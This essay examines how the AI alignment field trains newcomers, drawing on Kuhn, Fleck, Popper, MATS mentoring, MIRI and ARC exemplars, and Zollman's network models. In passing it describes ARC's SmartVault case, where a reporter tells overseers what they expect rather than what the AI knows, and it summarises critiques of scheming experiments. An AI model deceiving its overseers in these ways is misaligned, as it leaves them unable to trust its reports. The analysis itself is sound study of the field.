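Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. They take the word from Kuhn and mean that the field has no solved problems that everyone accepts as models for further work. Kuhn came to accept that such a field can still train newcomers into a fixed way of thinking, even though the field as a whole has not settled on one.

### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

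Kuhn's example of a field in this condition was the study of light before Newton. Some writers thought light consisted of particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought the eye itself sent something out. Each school concentrated on the effects its theory explained best and left the others for later. Because no writer could rely on shared foundations, each started from the beginning and often argued with rival schools as much as he investigated light.

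One alignment researcher has said that he works out where a new forum post fits from its author and a few keywords, because most approaches belong to a particular researcher or laboratory. But in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, he can tell where a paper fits from the type of result.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, says newcomers should expect to put a lot of effort into explaining how they see the problem and which tools they use, because readers will not share their "frames", his word for something close to framings. He thinks such explanations spread ideas and eventually help to create a paradigm.

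Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this gets Kuhn wrong. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status "because they are more successful than their competitors" at solving problems that practitioners consider acute. On Kwa's reading, a paradigm requires a result that rivals also find impressive. Researchers do not reach one by explaining their frames to one another until everyone accepts some average of them. He suggests that a newcomer find out which problems matter to researchers as different as Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau, then work on them with her own frames.

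Kuhn's history supports Kwa. Students of electricity in the early eighteenth century were also divided into schools, and Benjamin Franklin won most of them over partly by explaining the Leyden jar, which gave people of every school a shock. Alignment theorists have nothing comparable. A theorist can prove a theorem about idealised agents, but a rival who doubts that real systems will resemble those agents has no reason to be impressed. Wentworth's advice is still useful, because rivals who do not yet agree on which problems are acute have to explain their frames to each other to find out which ones are.

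Kwa also doubts that researchers should rely on Kuhn at all, for several reasons:

- Kuhn supported his theory with case studies. Kwa would want a study that defines "paradigm" precisely enough to test the theory on data from the decades since.
- Kuhn mostly described sciences that aim at discovery. Alignment researchers want to build something, a very capable AI that is good for humanity, so they largely agree about ends and are unsure about means.
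- Physicists have often found simple laws once they had the right concept, such as temperature. Kwa expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology.
- Until recently nobody had artificial agents to study, so nobody could test a theory of them. Kwa thinks Kuhn's ideas suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, better than they suit alignment as a whole.

He would rather see researchers study large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. His demand for data is fair, and it applies equally to Fleck and Polanyi. His point about ends is weaker, because two researchers who both want AI to be safe can still disagree about what would count as safe, which is a difference in framing.

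In his 1969 postscript Kuhn clarified that members of pre-paradigm schools also share the kinds of things he had called a paradigm, and that the nature of what they share changes when the field matures. A student who joined one of the early schools of optics would therefore have learned its examples, its standards and its picture of light. She might have learned them more firmly than a modern student does, because she had no common textbook to compare with her teacher's views, but she would also have met opponents sooner. A newcomer to alignment is in a similar position, since she may have only one mentor but can read other schools' objections underneath that mentor's posts.

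### How newcomers enter the field

Fleck thought future scientists first learn about their field from popular works, and many alignment researchers did. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the field to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent researchers say that his essays on the dangers of AI, or his Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join. Unlike the popular books Fleck described, which simplified what specialists had already written, Yudkowsky's essays were often the first statement of a problem. Newcomers who read them therefore get the original argument along with its author's way of posing the question.

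Many newcomers then read LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read both, but to join the Alignment Forum a person has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say doing alignment research for a living is not enough. In Fleck's terms, the esoteric circle decides whom to admit from the exoteric one. Transformer also quotes Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team, as saying it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

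The largest mentoring programme is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and an autumn cohort is running from 28 September to 4 December (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*). MATS says that 75 percent of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. These are the programme's own figures, and they don't show how many participants would have entered the field without it.

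Fellows apply to "streams", each of which has one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. They then spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Some stay for another 6 to 12 months. How much a mentor decides varies from stream to stream, as MATS describes:

- In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows.
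- In a stream on agent foundations, the mentor discusses his current research and the fellows' interests with them, and they aim to settle on a topic by the second week.
- In a large combined stream, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.

A fellow who has two weeks to choose a research question will probably take one that her mentor already has in mind. She then gets practice at that sort of question, and Kuhn thought that researchers learn what a good problem looks like through such practice. But she may have wanted to work on that sort of question before she applied.

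The programme selects for this. Applicants for experimental work take tests that, according to MATS, evaluate their "research taste" as well as technical skill. Research taste usually means judgment about which questions and approaches are promising. Applicants then rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and the programme uses both rankings to match them. So if the fellows in a stream later share their mentor's sense of what matters, some of them already had it when they arrived.

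### Four imaginary machines and two circles

Two circles have done much of the best-known work in alignment theory. One formed around Yudkowsky at MIRI and works on agent foundations, the study of what it would mean for a system to reason and choose well when it is part of the world it reasons about. The other is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Both have trained newcomers on imaginary cases that serve as exemplars, although most are unsolved.

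**Newcomb's problem** is older than the field. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box and a closed box, and the player can take the closed box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. A player who treats her own choice as evidence of what the predictor did would calculate:

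- Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

She takes only the closed box. Another player counts only what his choice can cause. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so he gives its presence a fixed probability *q*:

- Closed box only: $1,000,000*q*
- Both boxes: $1,000,000*q* + $1,000

He takes both, because that is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

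MIRI's researchers treated the player in Newcomb's problem as a computer program and supposed that the predictor could run a copy of it. The program and the copy must give the same answer, so the program seems to be choosing for both. A student who works on this case learns to ask what a program decides when the same calculation also runs elsewhere. She has no reason to ask how the program was built or why its goal is to get money, because the problem takes the program and its goal as given.

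In the **diamond maximizer** problem, Yudkowsky asked how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, given a computer of unlimited power. Because computing power is unlimited and the goal is only diamond, the programmer does not have to work out how to search for good plans or what people value. She might define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Suppose the program at first takes atoms to be indivisible, and then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in its new picture of the world is labeled "carbon", so it has to work out that the programmer meant a nucleus with six protons, and whether a nucleus with two extra neutrons still counts.

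This case teaches students to ask how a goal can refer to things in the world when a system keeps revising its picture of the world. It assumes that somebody writes the goal into the program. Developers of large neural networks instead train the network until it behaves as they want, and nobody knows in advance what goal, if any, it will acquire.

**The SmartVault** comes from a 2021 ARC report. An AI operates a vault protecting a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan with the best-looking picture. Some plans look good because a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked this out, since it had to predict the picture, but the people watching cannot tell.

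ARC asked how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions about what the AI knows. The trouble is that two very different reporters can pass the same training. When someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, they would answer as follows:

| Situation | Reporter that passes on what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would say |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
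| The diamond is gone and the camera works | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly, and both reporters get them right. If the trainers include the third by mistake, they will mark the honest reporter wrong. Students of this case learn to ask how to get true answers from a system when nobody can check those answers. They also learn ARC's way of working, in which one person proposes a training method and another tries to describe a plausible way for it to fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, so students have less reason to ask how often it would happen in practice. The case also assumes that the AI's knowledge contains an answer to the question.

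The search for a counterexample can itself be an exemplar, since students copy the procedure as well as the vault example. It resembles an imaginary machine in that the proposer has to defend a system nobody has built.

The table uses Kuhn's four components of a disciplinary matrix to compare the circles. Nobody has surveyed their members, so the entries are inferences from the circles' published problems and methods.

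| Component | Agent foundations, from MIRI | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic generalizations | The expected value of an action is the sum of the value of each outcome times its probability given the action. | Training favours a network that makes few errors on the training data, so the data cannot separate two networks that make the same errors. |
| Shared models | An AI is a reasoner with beliefs and a goal, inside the world it reasons about. | An AI is a trained network that may know things its answers do not disclose. |
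| Values | Definitions should be exact, and results should hold however capable the system is. | A method should survive every plausible counterexample and cost little more than ordinary training. |
| Exemplars | Newcomb's problem and the diamond maximizer | The SmartVault, and the exchange of proposals and counterexamples |

Members who share a formula may agree on less than they seem to, as Kuhn found with *f* = *ma*. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers both calculate expected value, but they get different answers because they disagree about what "given the action" means. Much research in agent foundations is about how to interpret that phrase.

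The two circles can also understand each other well. ARC's report discusses what happens if the AI's picture of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which is the difficulty in Yudkowsky's case. MIRI's version leads students to ask how to specify a goal, while ARC's leads them to ask how to get an honest answer. This difference in which questions come first would support the middle claim if mentors created it.

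### The two circles in 2026

Both circles have changed a good deal. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year to work independently. The approach continues at MATS, where Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, runs the agent foundations stream. His stated aim is to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI systems, which is broader than either of MIRI's exemplars.

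Demski says an applicant's fit for his stream is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. He warns that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. He evidently wants newcomers to arrive with some of the judgment that Polanyi thought apprentices get from a master.

ARC now tries to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their behaviour, according to the description it gave MATS for summer 2026. The SmartVault helps to explain why. If researchers could explain why a network predicts that the camera will show a diamond, they might notice when the prediction rests on a fake picture. Jacob Hilton runs ARC, and Transformer reports that Christiano has moved to a post in the US government. ARC's fellows spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers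 or learning about their work, and some have more than one mentor. The circle therefore depends less on one master than Polanyi's picture of apprenticeship suggests.

### What outsiders have studied

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the wider field of AI safety as an epistemic culture, sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term for the practices and arrangements through which a field produces knowledge and decides what to accept. Unlike "thought style", the term covers only what people do, not what they perceive. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four areas of activity they examined as online community-building, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

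*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes Ahmed's work as an ethnography and highlights its warnings about shared jargon, reliance on reputation, and the risk that everyone comes to think alike. But Ahmed's team illustrated a newcomer's path with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads the forums and ends up at an AI company. Their material shows that such a path exists, but not whether a real student's questions changed along the way.

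An outsider, such as a physicist, could not tell from the forums alone how much members disagree, because many opinions are never published. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. He chose fairly senior people he could reach, with varied opinions and backgrounds. He found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, at least to some degree, and two rejected it.

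Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, questioned the field's choice of exemplar. Researchers had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it was the latest breakthrough, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake with language models. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical arguments, and not thinking independently enough. These are opinions, and the last complaint is some evidence that people in the field do think independently. McLean interviewed nobody from MIRI, although many of his interviewees criticised it, so the interviews provide little evidence about one of the two circles above.

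The sharpest criticism of the field's methods came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Summerfield's team reviewed recent scheming papers and argued that they often rested on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated their results.

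Two of these criticisms concern bias, and two come closer to a framing. A researcher who picks out the most alarming transcript breaks a rule they accept. A researcher who has never said what would distinguish scheming from following instructions may do every step carefully and still be unable to tell which one the model did. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers want something else. Summerfield's team suggested running the same conflict with a harmless story, such as a model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the threatening story explains little of its behavior.

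Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that most of these papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community", and warned of groupthink. They did not measure the overlap or compare these authors with anyone else. They acknowledged that some of the papers used good methods, and they did not claim that scheming was impossible. Their review covers experiments published by mid-2025, not alignment theory or later models.

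The history of ape-language research contains a counterexample. Herb Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He recorded Nim's conversations, analysed them, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Terrace had shared his colleagues' hopes and their question, but he changed his mind because he had a record of signs that he could count.

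*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields", in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and money. It draws on a selection of safety experiments, a map of co-authorship, and job advertisements. On this account, people with mixed credentials connect institutions that would otherwise stay apart. This differs from the picture of a closed thought collective, but they could both be true, since a small theory group can be closed while the field around it is open.

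Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that people in the field would mostly agree that any work to reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety, yet often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. This resembles the difference between a belief people profess and a framing they use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. But 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts could evidently share the field's concern without knowing its vocabulary.

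Large studies of publications cover more people but miss much of alignment theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, while ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and harms that have already occurred. They left out blog posts, which seldom come with usable publication data, and said that studying the communities themselves would take sociological or anthropological work beyond their paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers and excludes anyone with only one paper. That rule would remove many newcomers, the people an investigator would most want to follow.

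### Likeness is not inheritance

These studies describe how people across AI safety resemble each other or differ from people outside it, but none measures whether newcomers inherit a framing within a mentor circle. Members of a field can be alike because they read the same essays, apply to the same funders, or joined for the same reason. No published study of alignment appears to have questioned newcomers before and after they worked with different mentors.

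MATS is well placed to try this because it has both sets of rankings. Some applicants miss a place with a mentor who ranked them almost as high as the people who got in. If the programme asked all applicants before the matching and a year later which questions they would most like to pursue, it could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out.

Some evidence counts against the idea that these circles tightly constrain how their members think. Members disagree openly, and often most sharply with people who have similar training. Alignment researchers repeat a remark that most people doing MIRI-style research think most others doing it are going about it all wrong. One researcher who agreed said this was much less true of academic papers, and blamed forums for rewarding criticism more than new proposals. Such disputes may also leave a shared framing unquestioned, since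 two people can disagree about the answer to Newcomb's problem without either doubting that it is the right problem.

People who moved between circles are better evidence. Christiano worked with MIRI researchers on a problem in logic years before he founded ARC, and then developed an approach that Yudkowsky publicly disputed. Alex Turner, whose complaints about "reward" and other terms came up earlier, rejected ideas he had worked on for thousands of hours. These cases show that leaving is possible, but they are also the cases outsiders hear about, because people who never questioned their training have no reason to write about it.

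The closest thing to evidence about mentors is a study of a related question: why researchers in AI safety and ethics so seldom run studies with human participants. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers valued such studies less than researchers who study AI's social effects, and collaborated less often across disciplines. But every group wanted to do more human research than it did. Respondents rated obstacles on a scale from 0 to 4, giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and their own preference not to do such studies 1.3. Most of the neglect therefore seems to come from practical constraints such as lack of time and funding, at least among researchers who were willing to answer the survey.

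Some of the interviewees had mentors who discouraged this kind of work. One doctoral student, who told Bo and colleagues of trying and failing to get through to an adviser, said he just wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve artificial general intelligence. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making the doctorate look like an ordinary one in AI. The thesis title might suggest that the adviser had passed on his questions, when the student had understood those questions well enough to use them to disguise different ones.

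## What a shared framing gains and costs a research group

The adviser in that interview was training a student to work on the problems he already had. Kuhn thought a mature science benefits from such training. At a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying creative scientific talent, he said that successful innovators must also be traditionalists. In *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963), he used the word "dogma" for what students accept from teachers and textbooks before they can judge the alternatives.

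### Kuhn's case for dogma

His argument has four premises:

1. Researchers who accept a fixed framing can study details, because they don't have to keep defending their starting points.
2. Detailed work gives them precise expectations.
3. Precise expectations let them notice anomalies, the results that their framing gave them no reason to expect and that they cannot easily fit in.
4. Anomalies that resist every attempt to remove them eventually lead researchers to change the framing.

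Mercury's orbit is a good example. Its closest point to the sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers who took Newton's mechanics for granted calculated how much of this shift the other planets cause. In modern figures, they cause about 532 arcseconds, which leaves 43 unexplained. Nobody could have noticed such a small discrepancy without the calculation, and few people would have done the calculation while they were still arguing about Newton's laws.

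Mercury's orbit supports the fourth premise less well, because astronomers lived with the discrepancy for more than fifty years, until Einstein offered a replacement for Newton's mechanics. Kuhn himself argued that almost any puzzle can also be read as evidence against the accepted theory. For example, Lorentz tried to solve puzzles that Einstein took as reasons to start again.

### Popper's objection and Kuhn's answer

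In July 1965, Kuhn defended normal science, which leaves accepted solutions unquestioned, at a London session chaired by the philosopher Karl Popper. In his reply, published in the same volume as Masterman's index of paradigms, Popper admitted that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it. But he thought a scientist who works this way "has been badly taught" and deserves pity. Such a person has learned to apply a technique without asking why it works. This reminded Popper of some engineering students in the 1930s who wanted only facts they could use and felt uneasy about disputed theories. He considered this attitude a danger to science and even to civilisation.

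Popper accepted some dogmatism because he thought that scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. But he objected to letting one theory dominate a field, and denied that this was normal. Thinkers had argued since antiquity over whether matter is continuous or made of atoms, and some had tried to combine the two ideas. Popper thought these arguments had been fruitful. If he was right, researchers can also find a theory's weak points by comparing it with a rival, without first spending decades working within it.

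Kuhn answered that scientists have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. He thought the remaining disagreement was about strategy. Popper wanted scientists to look for weak points at all times, whereas Kuhn wanted most of them to wait until something went wrong. He then limited his own advice to fields that meet four conditions:

- Researchers can derive concrete predictions about some natural phenomena.
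- For some of these phenomena, the predictions succeed consistently. Ptolemy's followers could say where a planet would be within known limits of error, but astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true.
- A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why they are only partly successful, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is difficult enough to need great talent.

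Kuhn used the term proto-sciences for fields that produce testable conclusions but do not yet progress in this way. His examples included chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own day. He wrote that Popper's critical strategy "seems to me the very best available" for fields without detailed guidance from a theory. He agreed with Masterman that philosophers already work this way, and thought they would stagnate if they followed his own advice instead. He also said that social scientists misread him if they hoped to improve their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then solving puzzles.

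Neither man had much evidence about what scientists ordinarily do, as the historian L. Pearce Williams told them. Michael Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821, although his published papers of the 1830s make him look like an ideal puzzle-solver who moved from one experiment to the next. He evidently did detailed work while questioning his starting points, so Kuhn's first premise is at best a claim about most scientists.

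### What could count as an anomaly in alignment theory?

Alignment theorists make few predictions that anyone can check, so their field does not meet the first two conditions of Kuhn's defence of dogma, and that defence does not cover it. But theorists do run into obstacles, and some of these might reveal flaws in their shared framing, as Mercury's orbit revealed a flaw in Newton's theory of gravity.

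When a theorist cannot prove what she hoped to prove, her colleagues usually conclude that she needs a better idea. Kuhn said much the same about normal science, where a failure counts against the scientist rather than the theory. A proof that something is impossible is harder to dismiss, and MIRI's researchers ran into one in 2013. They imagined an AI that acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The AI has to decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve it, the AI must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a set of axioms proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the axioms already prove the statement itself. The AI could therefore approve its successor only if its axioms already proved that every action the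 successor could take was safe, including the dangerous ones.

Nobody who accepted the set-up could dispute this result, just as the serologists could not dispute the results with beef heart. Some researchers then stopped requiring proof and turned to probability. In 2016 a group at MIRI published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The framing seems to have changed in response to this result, but Löb's theorem could show only that MIRI's assumptions did not fit together, not whether real AI systems would reason by proof at all. A framing can be consistent and still describe nothing that anyone will build. By contrast, astronomers learned about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds by observing the planet as well as by calculating.

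ARC's researchers routinely look for counterexamples to proposed training methods. Each counterexample eliminates a method, but the researchers expect to find one, so it is hardly an anomaly. A long run of failures might be an anomaly, since Kuhn thought that scientists begin to blame the theory when their most brilliant colleagues fail repeatedly. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows, received nearly 200 proposals, and still considered the problem unsolved. Its later turn towards explaining how networks work could be a response to such failures. However, the people who decide whether an imagined failure is plausible learned what is plausible from the same examples as the method's proposer. They are well placed to find a flaw in a method, but less likely to notice that the vault is a poor model of the systems people will use.

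The arrival of language models is the strongest candidate for a surprise from outside. Early theorists mostly asked how to specify an AI's goal, as in the diamond maximizer problem. Language models, which developers train to predict text, could discuss what people value before anyone had defined it. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong that this was evidence against what MIRI had written about how hard it is to specify human values. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act accordingly.

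Readers of the old essays can find support for both sides. The theorists had not said in advance what they would conclude if a system could talk sensibly about human values, so neither side could point to a failed prediction. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks, which makes the models look more like the goal-directed systems of the early theory, but it is just as unclear how much this should count in the theory's favour. The trouble is with Kuhn's second premise, because researchers learn little from a surprise if their expectations were vague. Before the next kind of system appears, alignment theorists could partly remedy this by writing down what their framing implies about it and what would make them abandon the framing.

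### Four doctors and a new treatment

Without reliable anomalies, a field needs some other way to keep people working on rival approaches. Kuhn thought differences between scientists like Einstein and Bohr served this purpose, because a group spreads its risk when its members disagree about when to give up on a theory.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman studied whether the way researchers communicate can preserve such disagreement. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment helps half of all patients. A new treatment helps either 60 percent or 40 percent, and nobody knows which. Each doctor has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 use the new treatment and the others use the old one. All the doctors then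 revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. They learn nothing from the old treatment's results, because they already know how well it works.

The revision follows Bayes's rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A belief of *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and a doctor hears of *s* successes and *f* failures with it, then

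new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(*s* − *f*)

Here ε is 0.1, so each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5.

In Zollman's example, four doctors start with beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one, which it is. Doctors C and D try it on one patient each, and neither patient recovers, which happens 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the doctors share their results, all four learn of both failures. D's belief, the highest of the four, falls to 0.46, so all four now prefer the old treatment. Using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never try the new one again.

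If the same doctors are arranged in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and each exchanges results only with the two beside them, C and D no longer hear from each other.

| Doctor | Belief at the start | After the failures, if everyone shares results | After the failures, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

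D keeps using the new treatment because she knows of only one failure. If her next three patients recover, B's belief rises to 0.59 and he starts using it too, and C then learns from B's results. The ring does not guarantee this, because D would give up if her next patient failed to recover. If C and D had been neighbours, both would have given up at once.

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each type and size of group, with starting beliefs chosen at random. A run ended when everybody had settled on the old treatment or was more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better. Groups connected in a ring found the better treatment most often. Groups in which everyone shared everything found it least often, but much faster. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with more of the possible connections tended to be less reliable. After disappointing results,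 about four times as many researchers switched treatments in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six.

In Zollman's small groups, it made no difference how unequally the connections were spread. This suggests that a famous mentor may not pose the kind of danger that Bala and Goyal worried about in a "royal family", a few individuals whom everybody watches. A ring with one extra member whom everyone could see did worse than a plain ring, but better than a group in which everyone saw everyone.

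### When less contact helps

Zollman believed that this ranking held for any success rates. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse contact often disappears. Zollman had used success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent, which are extremely hard to tell apart. In a group of ten with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the ring's advantage was below 2 percent when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it had disappeared by 52.5 percent.

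Larger groups also benefited less from sparse contact. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better option 99.12 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for rings, but they took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for rings. Sparse contact helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the options were nearly equally good; otherwise it mostly delayed the right answer.

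In an earlier version of the article, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reduced contact "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract drops the phrase, and the article is more cautious. They never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's original type of model, and they cite an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at difficult searches. But they think there are better remedies than keeping researchers apart. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks worse, or the field can require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both remedies keep the group from settling too early and let everyone use all the evidence.

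In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters only when a problem is difficult. He adds that researchers who explore an unpromising option bear the downsides themselves while the whole group benefits, so there may be too few of them. He also warns that some ways of preserving variety make a community more likely to split into hostile camps.

Alignment theory seems to fall within the narrow range, since it has few researchers, little data, and approaches that are hard to tell apart. But the researchers in the model get results from their trials. If nobody can run a trial, no belief changes, and it makes no difference who talks to whom. So a funder who wants rival approaches to survive is more likely to succeed by paying a few people to continue with an unpopular one than by keeping groups apart.

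### When everyone counts the same way

In Zollman's model, each researcher starts with a random belief, independent of the others'. With four researchers, the chance that all start below 0.5 is 1 in 16, and then nobody ever tries the new treatment. If one mentor trained all four and each copied the mentor's belief, the chance would be 1 in 2. Changing who communicates with whom afterwards could not help them, because they would have no results from the new treatment to share.

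The researchers also agree on what the options are and what counts as a success, both of which a framing settles. Suppose doctors record a success whenever a patient's fever falls, and the new treatment lowers fever in 60 percent of patients but saves only 40 percent of them. A doctor who starts at even odds and learns of 100 typical cases will hear of 60 successes and 40 failures. Her odds in favour of the new treatment will rise to 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, even though it is the worse treatment. Doctors in a ring would make the same mistake more slowly. Someone who asked whether fever was the right thing to measure might correct them, but nobody in the model can ask that. The model also has no third treatment, so sparse contact can protect only an option that somebody has already thought of.

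Masterman quotes Kuhn's account of a real case of this kind. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each used a standard test for the goodness of air on the gas now called oxygen. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. Both men found about one volume and took the gas for air. They worked in different countries but made the same mistake because they used the same test and read it in the same way.

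Kuhn did not think scientists should give up standard tests, since they could hardly do research without them. Priestley eventually tried other proportions, partly by accident. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost none of the gas was left, which could not have happened with ordinary air.

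## Whether researchers can notice and change a framing they absorbed

Priestley found his mistake partly by accident. To find a similar one on purpose, a researcher would have to notice an assumption she has never stated and then decide whether to keep it. Even if she notices her framing, she may conclude that it is a good one. Fleck thought that a group can also change its framing without noticing, because thought styles drift as people misunderstand one another.

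### Belonging to several collectives

Fleck thought people are hardly ever aware of their thought style, but he also said almost everyone belongs to several thought collectives. Someone who moves between two styles every week should have plenty of chances to notice that they differ.

Heydinger (2015), in *Fleck's Multiple Collectives*, used the second remark to fill a gap in Fleck's theory. If a collective determines how its members think, it is hard to see how its style could change. Heydinger suggested that each member belongs to a different mix of other collectives and so interprets the same observations a little differently. These differences can spread through the group as its members talk.

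This does more to explain how members come to differ than how they become aware of what they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Fleck, people usually belong to collectives so distant that their styles never conflict. A serologist who joins a climbing club, for example, is unlikely to encounter a competing view of antibodies there. Few people belong to even one esoteric circle, and belonging to two is rare. To notice a framing this way, a researcher would need to work in two groups that treat the same subject differently, as Kuhn did when he had to teach the history of a science he had learned as a physicist.

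Fleck thought that a distant collective could help researchers notice or change their framing. He suggested that people first noticed spermatozoa when absolute monarchy was collapsing, because those used to thinking about free persons were ready to see freely moving cells. The dates do not fit well, since Antonie van Leeuwenhoek reported spermatozoa in 1677, and Louis XIV ruled France as an absolute monarch for decades after that.

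A smaller change in whom researchers talk to may be enough for them to notice or change a framing. In a passage Ramanathan quotes, Fleck says that two people in a good conversation have thoughts that neither would have had alone or with someone else. He adds, "If a third person joins in, a new collective arises." A student who has only discussed her project with her supervisor might therefore think of different questions when a visitor joins them.

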